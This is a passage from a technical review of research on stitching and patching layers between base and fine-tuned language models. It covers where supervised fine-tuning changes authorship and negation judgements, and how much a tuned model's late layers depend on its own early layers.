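SFT raised d' on the negated statements to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the ceiling in Apertus. On the 300 pairs used for stitching, replacing the bottom eight layers of the Apertus base model with SFT layers raised d' from −0.87 to 1.21, and replacing twelve raised it to the ceiling of 4.15. When base layers replaced the bottom layers of the Apertus SFT model, d' was still 4.15 with eight replaced, but fell to 1.33 with twelve and to −0.94 with sixteen, close to the base model's score. The OLMo 2 SFT model had a d' of 3.20, which rose to 3.76 with the bottom eight layers replaced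 by base layers and fell to 0.38 with sixteen replaced.

In Apertus, SFT layers 1 to 12 are enough for the full repair, but so are SFT layers 9 to 32. Only layers 9 to 12 are in both sets, which makes them the obvious candidates. Laubrock concludes that the repair involves layers 9 to 16, with some contribution from the layers below. But each of these hybrids takes all the layers below a single cut from one model and all those above it from the other, so it can't test a middle block by itself. Transplanting only layers 9 to 12 into the base model would test that block alone.

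The contrast with authorship is clear even without that experiment. Replacing the bottom eight layers of the Apertus SFT model with base layers reverses the whole effect of SFT on the textbook summaries but leaves the repair of negated statements intact. However, the SFT model is at ceiling on negated statements, so d' wouldn't show a small loss.

The two judgements may need different amounts of processing. Much of the evidence for authorship is in the choice of words. On the chats, a probe on the average of the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as probes on deep layers. To judge a negated statement, a model has to combine a fact with the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the early layers separate true from false along opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements, and that these directions line up only in later layers.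 If Apertus and OLMo 2 work similarly, SFT has little to repair in their lowest layers, where the models haven't yet combined the fact with the negation.

### Hybrids outside their parents' range

Several hybrids judged better or worse than both of their parent models. With eight SFT layers at the bottom of the Apertus base model, d' on the textbook summaries was −0.50, compared with +0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. With only the first layer from the SFT model, d' was +0.73. On these texts, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the range between their parents' scores.

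Part of the drop to −0.50 could come from the tuned lower layers passing the base upper layers a state they never normally receive, which complicates the claim that the early layers carry the change. Laubrock therefore concludes that the early weights are enough to transfer the difference to the other model, but not that the difference arises in those layers.

The evidence mostly suggests that general damage from stitching is not the cause. Perplexity was between 6.0 and 6.7 for the Apertus hybrids and between 8.2 and 9.4 for the OLMo 2 hybrids, so all of them could still predict ordinary text. The Apertus hybrid with a d' of −0.50 did show some disturbance, though, giving the two answer words a combined probability of only 39 percent, compared with 68 percent in the base model and 83 percent in the SFT model.

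Joining layers from the two models also had little effect on the control task, judging miscellaneous facts. The base and SFT models had d' values of 1.37 and 1.60 in Apertus, and 1.78 and 1.74 in OLMo 2. The hybrids' values stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range, and only one of the 28 was reliably outside it.

This control is weak because the models judged these facts well above chance but the textbook summaries close to chance. When a model barely distinguishes two classes, their scores overlap heavily, and a small disturbance can change the ranking. The proper control would be a judgement near chance that SFT had not changed. Laubrock acknowledges this but didn't run one.

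The models also judged the chats near chance, and none of the chat hybrids scored outside its parents' range. But that set had only 61 independent originals, so the estimates were less precise and an overshoot would be harder to detect. On the negated statements, the OLMo 2 hybrid with eight base layers scored 3.76, above the SFT model's 3.20 and far from chance. Being close to chance may explain some of the overshoots, but probably not all.

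An Apertus hybrid whose bottom eight layers came from the base model judged the textbook summaries slightly better than either the base model or the SFT model. Laubrock suggests that such combinations could repair side effects of tuning. It is not yet known whether this hybrid still follows instructions as well as the SFT model.

### Patching by position in the prompt

Laubrock used activation patching to find where in the prompt the change sits, separately patching the instruction before the text, the text itself, and everything after it. The last part contains the question and the cue *Antwort:* ("answer:"). The model forms its answer at the final token. Because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the final token must get information about the text either directly from the text's tokens or through the tokens in between.

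For the textbook summaries, d' at layer 16 depended mainly on which model supplied the states after the text. When the Apertus SFT model received the base model's states for the text, d' was −0.11, close to its usual −0.04. When it received the base model's states after the text, d' rose to +0.41, almost the base model's level. In the opposite direction, the SFT model's states for the text left the base model at +0.43, while its states after the text lowered it to −0.42. OLMo 2 behaved the same way.

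An exchange at layer 16 alone cannot show that SFT left the processing of the text unchanged. By that layer, the tokens after the text have already attended to the recipient's own version of it in the layers below, so a new version may come too late to have an effect. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange at 12 depths, and the two models differed in the lower half of the network.

In Apertus, the SFT model's text states transferred 22 to 46 percent of the decline to the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 onward. In OLMo 2, the text states transferred nothing at any depth, but the states of the instruction before the text transferred about a third to a half of the decline at layers 6 to 10. That instruction already mentions humans and AIs as the two possible authors, so the models process the text with roughly the coming question in context. The change in Apertus's text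 states could be specific to the authorship judgement or a general change in how the lower layers process text.

For the negated statements, the two models swapped roles. The table shows how much of the repair the OLMo 2 base model gained when it received the SFT model's states at one depth:

| Depth of the exchange | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 22% | 36% |
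| Layer 12 | 82% | 37% |
| Layer 14 | 67% | 52% |
| Layer 16 | 33% | 97% |

Most of the repair is in the statement's tokens at layer 12 and has reached the tokens after them by layer 16. From layer 20 onward, the statement's states transfer none of the repair, and the final token's state alone transfers 89 percent. The two shares at layer 12 add up to more than 100 percent, so they aren't separate portions of the repair. The simplest explanation is that SFT changes how the model processes the negated statement, and the later tokens then receive the result through attention.

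The upper layers of the OLMo 2 base model had never received the SFT model's representation of a negated statement, but they could use it almost as well as the SFT model's own upper layers could. In OLMo 2, then, the base model's readout was adequate, and SFT improved the representation it read. The title *Represented but misread* fits Apertus better. In that model, the statement's states never transferred more than 23 percent of the repair, while the states after the statement transferred 96 percent at layer 10.

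The truth prompt puts the question before the statement, so the OLMo 2 result might only show that SFT taught the model to process a statement in light of a preceding question. Laubrock tested this by putting the statement first. The SFT model's states for the statement still transferred 75 percent of the repair at layer 12. Since those states were computed before the question appeared, SFT must have changed how the model processes negated statements even without a question before them.

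The same tests on two Gemma 3 models compared the base model with the finished instruction-tuned one, because Google released no checkpoint in between. They are less reliable, because the base models gave the two answer words a combined probability of only 19 and 26 percent. From about the middle of each network, the tokens after the statement again carried the whole repair. Below that, the models differed:

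- In Gemma 3 4B, the tuned model's states for the statement transferred at most 19 percent of the repair to the base model. But the base model's states for the statement almost abolished the repair in the tuned model, lowering d' from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The tuned states were therefore necessary but nowhere near sufficient.
- In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90 percent of the repair at layer 16 of 48, when the tokens after the statement carried only 9 percent.

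In all four models, the change is at the positions after the statement from mid-depth on, as it is for authorship in Apertus and OLMo 2. This resembles Loos and Eberle's cache exchange, where much of the tuned behaviour depended on tokens between the user's request and the answer. We can't tell from copied states where the change began. Laubrock points out that exchanging the statement's states at all layers up to a given depth would help to settle this, but didn't do it.

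Patching every position amounts to stitching, so the two methods should agree if the code is correct. The patching results therefore don't independently support the stitching results.

### Why SFT helped one judgement and harmed the other

Laubrock searched the SFT data of both models for examples of the two judgements. The OLMo 2 data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, and the Apertus data contained an estimated 2,300, based on a sample. Neither search found a request to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. SFT may therefore have taught the models to read true-or-false questions properly, while changing their authorship judgements only by accident. However, the search used fixed patterns and could have missed requests worded differently.

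A training experiment tested the idea more directly. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations and added 1,994 authorship judgements of German news texts, with either correct or random labels. Other versions received only the conversations, or the same texts with an unrelated question about their topic. These are the d' values, averaged over three runs:

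| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on two thousand correctly labelled examples taught the model to judge authorship in a way that carried over to textbook summaries but made it worse on chats. Features that suggest AI writing in news can suggest human writing in chats. A probe trained to recognize AI-written news in the base model ranked the chats in the wrong order, and the answers of the models trained on correct labels correlated with the probe's scores (rank correlation 0.68). The training apparently taught the model to use information it already had, even on texts where that information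 was misleading.

The experiment doesn't explain the original decline. The version trained only on conversations judged the textbook summaries as the base model did (d' of −0.12), whereas the official SFT model had a d' of −0.50. The conversation-only version had seen only about 2 percent of the official data and learned through small LoRA corrections, so it may have missed whatever caused the decline. Laubrock examined these models with probes but didn't report stitching them, so we don't know whether a judgement taught on purpose would depend on the same early layers as one that changed by accident.

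### Other models and a third judgement

The study localized the authorship judgement in two models because few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, and because SFT must change a judgement enough for the change to be traced. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, for example, already judged negated statements perfectly. All the models in the study have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the stitching used plain prompts without a chat template.

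Laubrock also tested a third judgement, whether a hotel review came from a real guest or from someone paid to invent it. This time the hybrids combined base models with finished ones. In Qwen3 8B, tuning raised d' from 0.06 to 0.50, and in the hybrids this gain built up over layers 2 to 18, a wider range than for either of the other judgements. In Gemma 3 4B, tuning lowered d' from 0.45 to 0.08, but the hybrids' results were too irregular to show which layers caused the decline.

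Researchers who train their own models can save as many checkpoints as they want. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) uses checkpoints saved at different points during SFT to build hybrids of speech language models with 28 or 36 layers. It joins the base and tuned layers in both directions, trying a cut after each layer. Comparing these hybrids can show whether the layers responsible for a change stay the same as training continues, which comparing only finished checkpoints can't.

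## Why a tuned model's late layers may need its early layers

In some of Laubrock's hybrids, the effect of the tuned upper layers depended on which model's lower layers fed them. Zhou measured this dependence directly in a study first published in May 2026 and later revised. If a transplant traces a behaviour to a tuned model's late layers, those layers might produce it from any state the base model passes them, or they might need states that only the tuned early layers produce. Zhou found examples of both among models trained from the same base.

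### Four runs at one disagreement

Zhou gives the base model and the tuned model the same prompt, without a chat template, and has each continue it with the most probable token at every step. At the first position where the outputs differ, the tuned model's token becomes the target token t⁺ and the base model's the comparison token t⁻. Both models have the same input up to that point, so the difference must come from their weights.

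The next step is to join the models at a fixed cut and run the whole sequence in four combinations. U_B and U_D are the states written by the early layers of the base model and the tuned model (D stands for "descendant"), and L_B and L_D are their late stacks. For each combination, Zhou calculates the margin

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

which is positive if the combination prefers the tuned model's token. Replacing the base late stack with the tuned one changes the margin by

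Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

when the base model's early layers supply the states, and by

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

when the tuned model's early layers do. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

The tuned late stack works equally well on either model's states if C is near zero, and better on the tuned model's states if C is positive. In the toy example from the beginning, with layer 2 as the late stack, Δ_B is 0.5, Δ_D is 2.5 and C is 2.0. An experiment that only puts base layers into the top of a tuned model measures Δ_D, so it can't detect this dependence.

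C is symmetrical. Rearranging the same four margins shows that C is also how much more effect the tuned early layers have under a tuned late stack than under a base one. A positive value therefore means that the two tuned halves have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and "the late layers need the early layers" is only one way to describe this.

The choice of tokens does not guarantee a positive C. The margins of both unmixed models enter C with a plus sign. At these positions, the tuned model always prefers t⁺, which raises C, while the base model always prefers t⁻, which lowers it.

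### Five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models

Zhou tested five pairs on 600 prompts, treating roughly the last 40 percent of the layers as the late stack. Half of the prompts were conversational, a quarter asked for a particular format, and a quarter were harmful requests or harmless ones on sensitive subjects. On average, the tuned late stack added 0.759 logits to the margin after base states and 2.439 after tuned states. The difference, C, is 1.680 (95 percent confidence interval 1.603 to 1.757). The smaller increase roughly doubles the odds of t⁺ over t⁻, and the larger one multiplies them by about 11.

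The full difference in margin between the base and tuned models averaged 4.991 logits. Subtracting Δ_D gives the effect of the one combination not yet mentioned, tuned early layers with a base late stack:

| Early layers | Late stack | Margin compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| base | base | 0 |
| base | tuned | +0.759 |
| tuned | base | +2.552 |
| tuned | tuned | +4.991 |

The tuned early layers alone therefore achieve more than three times as much as the tuned late layers alone, but they also make up more of the network.

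The models' top choices show the same thing. Installing the tuned late stack made t⁺ the most probable token in 22.3 percent of cases when the stack received base states and in 51.3 percent when it received tuned states. Since t⁺ is by definition the complete tuned model's top choice, the base late stack must already have produced it from tuned states in nearly half of the cases.

C was positive in every family, but its size varied:

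| Model pair | C | Full difference in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.253 | 5.358 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.302 | 3.995 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.464 | 3.938 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.847 | 5.227 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.534 | 6.437 |

The tuned late stack's effect also depends on the prompts. In a separate test with more factual and reasoning questions, the stack lowered the margin by 1.176 logits when it ran on base states, making the tuned model's token less likely. C was still positive, at 1.812.

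It is easy to misjudge a late component by studying only the tuned model. In that model, the late-layer MLPs seem to produce the tuned answer, because they supported t⁺ much more strongly than the middle-layer MLPs did (0.986 compared with 0.136). But when Zhou put the tuned model's late MLP updates into the base model, the margin rose by only 0.004 logits.

Part of C may reflect scale. A late stack that stretched every difference between tokens would have a larger effect on states that already differ more, even if it used no new information from the early layers. Tuned models tend to give more extreme scores. In Laubrock's authorship tests, the standard deviation of scores within a class of texts ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and from 0.61 to 2.89 in the tuned ones. Stretching alone can't explain the five-family average, because it would strengthen the base model's preference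 for t⁻, whereas the tuned late stack weakened it. It could explain more of the result on the factual and reasoning questions, where the tuned late stack pushed base states further towards t⁻.

### Portable and dependent late layers in the Llama family

Zhou also compared seven models that different developers had trained from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B, so neither architecture nor starting point can explain the differences between the models. All seven comparisons used the same 1,400 prompts and the same cut, with 19 layers below it and 13 above.

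OpenMath2 was fine-tuned on worked mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama was trained to imitate a reasoning model. Meta Instruct and Hermes-3 are general assistants, and the three Tulu models are versions of another assistant after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. The table gives C on all prompts and, for five of the models, the effect of the late stack on instruction and format prompts.

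| Descendant | C, all prompts | Δ_B, instruction and format prompts | Δ_D, instruction and format prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 | 1.411 | 1.052 |
| Tulu SFT | 0.458 | 0.608 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 1.391 | | |
| Meta Instruct | 1.570 | 1.018 | 2.070 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.646 | | |
| Tulu DPO | 1.732 | 1.065 | 2.196 |
| Tulu Final | 2.202 | 1.041 | 2.407 |

On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits when given the base model's states and by 3.275 when given OpenMath2's own, so C was −0.154, with a confidence interval that includes zero. These late layers are portable because their effect is large and nearly the same whether or not the early layers had the mathematical training. On the same prompts, the average C of the instruction-following models was 1.670.

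The late layers of Meta Instruct and the later Tulu stages depend on their own early layers. They lose about half of their effect on instruction and format prompts when the base model supplies the states, though their Δ_B is still about 1 logit in each case. Most of the difference between Tulu SFT and Tulu Final comes from the larger effect that Tulu Final's late layers have when paired with their own early layers.

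Reporting only C would be misleading too, because C is zero when the late stack does nothing. Zhou therefore recommends reporting both Δ_B and C, but doesn't report Δ_B or Δ_D for two controls, small LoRA adapters that continued the base model's pretraining on code or biomedical text. Both adapters learned something, since they improved prediction of new text in their subject by almost 5 percent. Their C on the general prompts was −0.002 and 0.018, which Zhou takes as evidence that further training doesn't automatically make late layers dependent. But their late stacks may have had little effect on these prompts, and C alone can't rule that out. On biomedical prompts, C for the biomedical adapter rose to 0.283.

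Comparing the released models can't establish why some late layers are portable and others dependent, because the models differ in their data, training objective, amount of training and number of stages, and any of these could affect C. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, since the instruction-following models depended on their early layers even for mathematics. Each descendant also disagrees with the base model at different positions and over different tokens, so the seven values of C don't measure exactly the same thing.

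Zhou removed this last difference for the Tulu stages by scoring them all on the disagreements between the base model and Tulu Final. C was 0.419 after SFT, 1.216 after DPO and 1.455 at the end. The corresponding stages of OLMo 2 gave 0.773, 1.629 and 1.924. When Zhou instead used the disagreements between the Llama base and Tulu SFT, the SFT model still had a C of only 0.401, compared with 1.322 for Tulu Final. This suggests that the SFT model doesn't score low merely because it often doesn't prefer the final model's token yet. Most of the measured dependence had therefore appeared by the end of the DPO stage. This doesn't show that DPO as a method causes it, because the stage also used new data and built on the SFT stage's changes.

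### The same answers, requested in words or in codes

To isolate one possible cause, Zhou trained pairs of models that gave the same answers to the same questions and differed only in how the prompt requested the format. Each question appeared once in each of four formats, with the answer in plain text, as a JSON object, in an XML field, and spelled backwards. One model in each pair received the request in ordinary words, and the other received an invented code, such as DAX, which always stood for the same format and meant nothing to the base model before training.

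Zhou trained both models with LoRA on 1,928 examples, using the same settings and number of updates. The training was repeated with three random seeds on each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B. Every trained model used the requested format in at least 99.8 percent of test cases, and the total size of the weight changes was similar within each base. The models in each pair had therefore learned their task about equally well.

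Zhou then measured C at the first token of the answer in 468 test cases. Here t⁺ was the correct token, and t⁻ was the token the base model preferred when the prompt contained no format request.

| Seed | Qwen: C with words | Qwen: C with codes | Qwen: difference | Llama: C with words | Llama: C with codes | Llama: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.825 | 3.877 | 3.053 | −4.547 | −2.453 | 2.094 |
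| 61 | 0.370 | 9.874 | 9.504 | −6.220 | −2.499 | 3.721 |
| 62 | 1.577 | 5.712 | 4.134 | −3.817 | 2.910 | 6.727 |

Using codes raised C by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen (confidence interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 on Llama (2.11 to 6.70). C rose in all six comparisons, which would happen once in 64 times if increases and decreases were equally likely. The size of the increase is much less certain, because the largest increase on each base was about three times the smallest, and without seed 61 the Qwen average would be 3.59.

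Zhou suggests routing as an explanation. The base model can already interpret a request for JSON, so its early layers can supply a state that the tuned late stack can use. It can't interpret an invented code, so some layers must learn the code's meaning during tuning. If early layers learn this, the late stack depends on them. The late layers could have learned the codes by themselves, because they can attend to the positions where the codes appear, but the increase in C suggests that the early layers did some of the learning.

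The Llama results complicate this explanation. C was negative in all three models trained with ordinary words and in two of the three trained with codes, so these late stacks had more effect on the base model's states than on states from their own early layers. This could happen if the tuned early layers already lead the base late stack to the right token, so the tuned late stack has little to add and the two halves are partly redundant, as in an OR gate. In that case, the codes made the halves of the Llama models less interchangeable, but they made the late stack work better on its own early layers' states in only one of three runs. One could check this with Δ_B and Δ_D for each run, but Zhou reports only C.

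The comparison token, t⁻, also affects the result. In the original analysis, t⁻ was the base model's preferred alternative under each model's own prompt, so the two models in a pair shared a t⁻ in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou switched to a shared comparison token before combining the runs, and rescored the one run completed before the change. Measuring only the logit of the correct token, without t⁻, gave almost the same increase on Llama (4.13) but a smaller one on Qwen (2.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.05). The evidence from Qwen is therefore weaker than the main figure suggests.

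The experiment shows that two models can learn to give the same answers and still split the computation differently between early and late layers. It doesn't explain the differences between the released Llama descendants. Meta Instruct, for example, also learned to follow requests in ordinary language, yet its C is clearly positive.

### Missing information or a mismatch

Δ_B could also be low because the base model's states contain what the tuned late stack needs, but in a form it can't use. Zhou's rotation test, described at the beginning, makes the simplest version of this unlikely, because rotating one model's coordinates onto the other's left C almost unchanged. A learned map, of the kind researchers use to join separately trained models, could correct more complicated distortions, but the study didn't include one.

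The position of the cut doesn't explain the interaction either. C was positive in all five families at every cut Zhou tried:

| Cut, as a share of the network's depth | Average C |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.667 |
| 50% | 1.795 |
| 60% | 1.692 |
| 70% | 1.418 |
| 80% | 1.146 |
| 90% | 0.843 |
| Before the last layer | 0.340 |

C falls as the cut moves towards the top because the late stack contains fewer tuned layers. Even the last layer alone had a slightly larger effect after tuned states than after base states. There are no results for cuts below 40 percent, where Laubrock found much of the change in authorship judgements.

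Zhou also tested what the base states lack. Changing the states by the same amount but in scrambled directions produced an interaction 31 percent of its usual size. Most of the interaction therefore depends on the direction of the change, though apparently not all.

Zhou also tried to repair the hybrid for five Llama descendants by adding the difference between the tuned and base states just before the last three layers. Adding the complete difference restored 93 percent of the missing margin, and adding only the part along 256 directions, chosen on other prompts, restored 63 percent. Random changes to the state restored nothing, and reversing the difference made the margin worse. The tuned late layers can evidently work on a base state once it is shifted in the right directions, which would be surprising if the two models stored information in incompatible forms. But a difference taken from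 another descendant also had some effect, so part of the shift seems to be common to several kinds of tuning.

Laubrock's probes show where in the prompt the two models' states differ. At the tokens of the text under judgement, a probe trained on either the base model or the finished tuned model worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d' at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. For these prompts at least, a tuned late stack in a base model receives states fairly similar to the tuned model's for most of the text, and different ones mainly at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

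### From one token to a whole answer

Zhou describes the result only as evidence about next-token prediction. The study doesn't generate text with the hybrids, so a large C doesn't show that a hybrid would follow instructions badly, and OpenMath2's portable late stack might not help the base model solve more problems.

At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56 percent as large as at first disagreements. When Zhou compared the same two tokens at a position before the models disagreed, C was only 3 percent as large. The interaction is therefore strongest where tuning changes the model's choice, and its size there is weak evidence about the many positions where both models would write the same word.

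To look beyond a single token, Zhou had the unmodified base and tuned models write short continuations, then measured the probability each hybrid assigned to them. For four instruction-following Llama descendants, C rose from 1.50 for the first token alone to 2.71 when the score included eight more. Excluding continuations that were too short doesn't explain the increase, because the first-token value among the rest was only 1.17. Shuffling the tuned model's words reduced C to 0.87.

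In this test, the sign of C for OpenMath2 depended on which model's final normalization and output head all the combinations used. With eight additional tokens on mathematics prompts, C was −4.67 with OpenMath2's and +1.81 with the base model's. The choice of output head made almost no difference to the five-family average. OpenMath2's late layers can therefore safely be called portable only for the first token on which the two models disagree.

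Another experiment tested whether these single tokens matter for the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhou found the first disagreement that involved content, forced the tuned model to continue with either its own token or the base model's, and let it finish alone. Meta Instruct solved 74.9 percent of the problems after its own token and 71.7 percent after the base model's. For Tulu Final, the figures were 80.9 and 78.4 percent. One token can affect whether the model reaches the right answer. However, both conditions used the complete tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show what a hybrid would do.

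### Related evidence

No one appears to have published a direct replication. Laubrock cites the study, and the stitching experiments include the same four combinations, although they weren't designed to test it. Their measure, d', is closer to performance on a complete task than the margin at one disagreement is. With a cut after layer 8 in Apertus, the SFT late stack lowered d' on the chat messages by 0.04 when placed on top of base early layers and by 0.42 when placed on top of SFT early layers. The harm it did to this judgement therefore depended almost entirely on the early layers.

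For negated statements, the same late stack raised d' by 5.02 when placed on top of base layers but by only 2.94 on top of SFT layers. The second gain is smaller because the SFT early layers had already repaired part of the judgement and d' has a ceiling. A single late stack can thus depend on tuned early layers for one task and work without them for another, so portability isn't a fixed property of a model, which fits Zhou's finding that C varies with the prompts.

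*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) provides evidence on whether untuned late layers can use tuned states. The experimenters trained a model to keep to the right answer when the prompt suggested a wrong one. They then copied the trained model's internal state at layer 26 into the model as it was before this training, and let the untrained upper layers finish. On prompts where only the trained model had been right, the patched model answered correctly 78 percent of the time. Patching early layers helped very little. As in Zhou's results, upper layers without the new training could often use the trained states, but the copied state already includes the effects of the trained layers below it.

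*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) did a similar swap between the SFT and final checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but exchanged written reasoning instead of internal states. Each checkpoint wrote out its reasoning for 100 addition problems, then gave a final answer after reading either its own reasoning or the other's.

| Model giving the answer | After the SFT model's reasoning | After the final model's reasoning |
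|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 91% | 95% |

The final model's reasoning helped both models, and it helped the SFT model slightly more. The interaction was −3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 1, so Dalton found no sign that a model must write the reasoning itself to benefit from it. Written reasoning may transfer between models more easily than internal states because both models can already read ordinary text. The comparison is also less demanding than Zhou's, since both checkpoints had been through SFT and solved 99 and 98 percent of the problems when they received no reasoning.

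## Joining models that were trained separately

When two networks don't share a base, researchers have to train a small map that converts one network's states into states the other can use. Experiments with such maps show how much a shared base contributes to a transplant. However, a trained map may create the fit it is supposed to measure, a problem that direct copying avoids.

### Why separately trained networks need a map

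Stitching began with image recognition. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) replaced the lower layers of AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, with those of a similar network trained on the same photographs. When they passed the states from these layers unchanged to the rest of AlexNet, the hybrid misclassified more than 99 percent of the images, about as many as random guessing among 1,000 categories would.

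They then inserted a stitching layer, which is a set of linear filters, and trained only that layer on the classification task. The error was now 46 percent with the first four convolutional layers replaced and 50 percent with all five replaced, compared with 43 percent for AlexNet itself. Layers from a network trained to recognize scenes fitted less well, with errors of 54 and 65 percent.

The replacement layers had therefore supplied most of the necessary information, but in a form that AlexNet's upper layers couldn't use. Suppose there are two models, and each model's state consists of two numbers. Model A uses the first number for "this request is harmful" and the second for "this text is French", and model B uses them the other way round. For a harmful request in English, A's state is (1, 0), which B's upper layers would treat as a harmless request in French. Swapping the two numbers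 solves the problem.

In a real model, the state has thousands of numbers, and a piece of information usually corresponds to a direction that involves many of them. The usual map is therefore affine, meaning that it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

h_B ≈ P h_A + b

If each model's state has 4,096 numbers, P and b together have about 16.8 million entries, and the experimenters have to fit them to data.

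Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to measure similarity. They defined a stitching penalty:

penalty = loss of the hybrid with the best map − loss of the network that supplies the upper layers

If the penalty is near zero, the new lower layers can substitute for the ones they replaced. The penalty can also be negative, as when lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on only 10,000. Joining image networks that differed only in their random starting weights raised the error by at most 3 percentage points, whichever layer they were joined at. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports similar results for networks trained on photographs of faces. It also reports that networks trained on different datasets fit together well, especially in the lower layers.

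### Stitching language models

Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, stitched language models together with a linear map trained to minimize the hybrid's next-token loss. They joined OPT models of different sizes, Pythia models of different sizes, and Mistral-7B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have different developers and tokenizers. The hybrids worked with the cut at a range of depths, though they predicted text somewhat worse than the original models. One Pythia hybrid wrote a fluent sentence stating that functional MRI produces images of the heart.

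The embedding layer was extremely hard to join to any other part of a model, and late layers fitted less well than middle ones. But the middle of one model could be joined to a point near the start of another. For example, the layers of Pythia-410M up to layer 15 worked when placed below layers 2 to 23 of Pythia-1.4B. Baek and colleagues infer that middle layers still hold information about individual tokens, which the map can recover.

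Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained their maps to reproduce the other model's states instead of to predict text. For each pair of models from one family, they

1. fixed a layer in the smaller model,
2. chose the layer in the larger model whose states correlated best with it, using SVCCA, a method that compares the main directions of variation in two sets of states,
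3. trained one affine map from the smaller model to the larger and another in the opposite direction, minimizing the squared error of both,
4. added a penalty that encourages each map to undo the other.

This matched layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 4 of Pythia-160M, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the next-token loss on web text, where lower is better.

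| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller below, larger above | Larger below, smaller above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen, Merullo and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models, but no hybrid predicted text better than the smaller model did alone. The hybrids' perplexity was 23 to 150 percent higher than that of the model that supplied their upper layers. By contrast, the perplexities of Laubrock's Apertus hybrids, which joined base and SFT layers without a map, were all within 12 percent of one another. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models in the table also differ in size.

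The maps lost little information. Mapping the smaller model's states into the larger model's coordinates and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1 percent. The larger model's upper layers therefore received nearly everything the smaller model needed to predict text, but they couldn't use it as well as the smaller model could. Even after the coordinates are converted, two models can need different information at the point where they are joined.

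Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, joined two models with different architectures. One was a version of Pythia, an ordinary transformer, and the other was RWKV-4-Raven, a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary from token to token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. The researchers chose a favourable pair, since both models have 32 layers, states of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer, and were pretrained on the same corpus.

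Their map is a small neural network with 268.5 million parameters, 1.9 percent of the two models' combined total. It converts both models' states into a common form, from which it can reconstruct the states of either. A single map serves all 32 layers. They trained it without next-token loss, using only 2,075 short passages from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers.

The hybrids answered multiple-choice science questions from two benchmarks, ARC-Easy and SciQ, on which guessing gives about 25 percent. Pythia alone scored 65.3 percent on ARC-Easy and 81.0 percent on SciQ, and RWKV alone scored 61.8 and 67.0 percent.

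| Layers from the lower model | RWKV below Pythia: ARC-Easy | RWKV below Pythia: SciQ | Pythia below RWKV: ARC-Easy | Pythia below RWKV: SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| 9 | 59.0 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| 17 | 48.6 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 68.0 |
| 25 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 59.6 | 69.9 |

All the hybrids scored well above chance, but significantly below Pythia. Only one result, the 70.9 percent on SciQ, was significantly better than RWKV's, and this advantage disappeared when the answers were scored another way. Some of the loss comes from the map itself. When Kotama and colleagues sent Pythia's states through the map and back into Pythia, its SciQ score fell from 81.0 to between 70.1 and 74.8.

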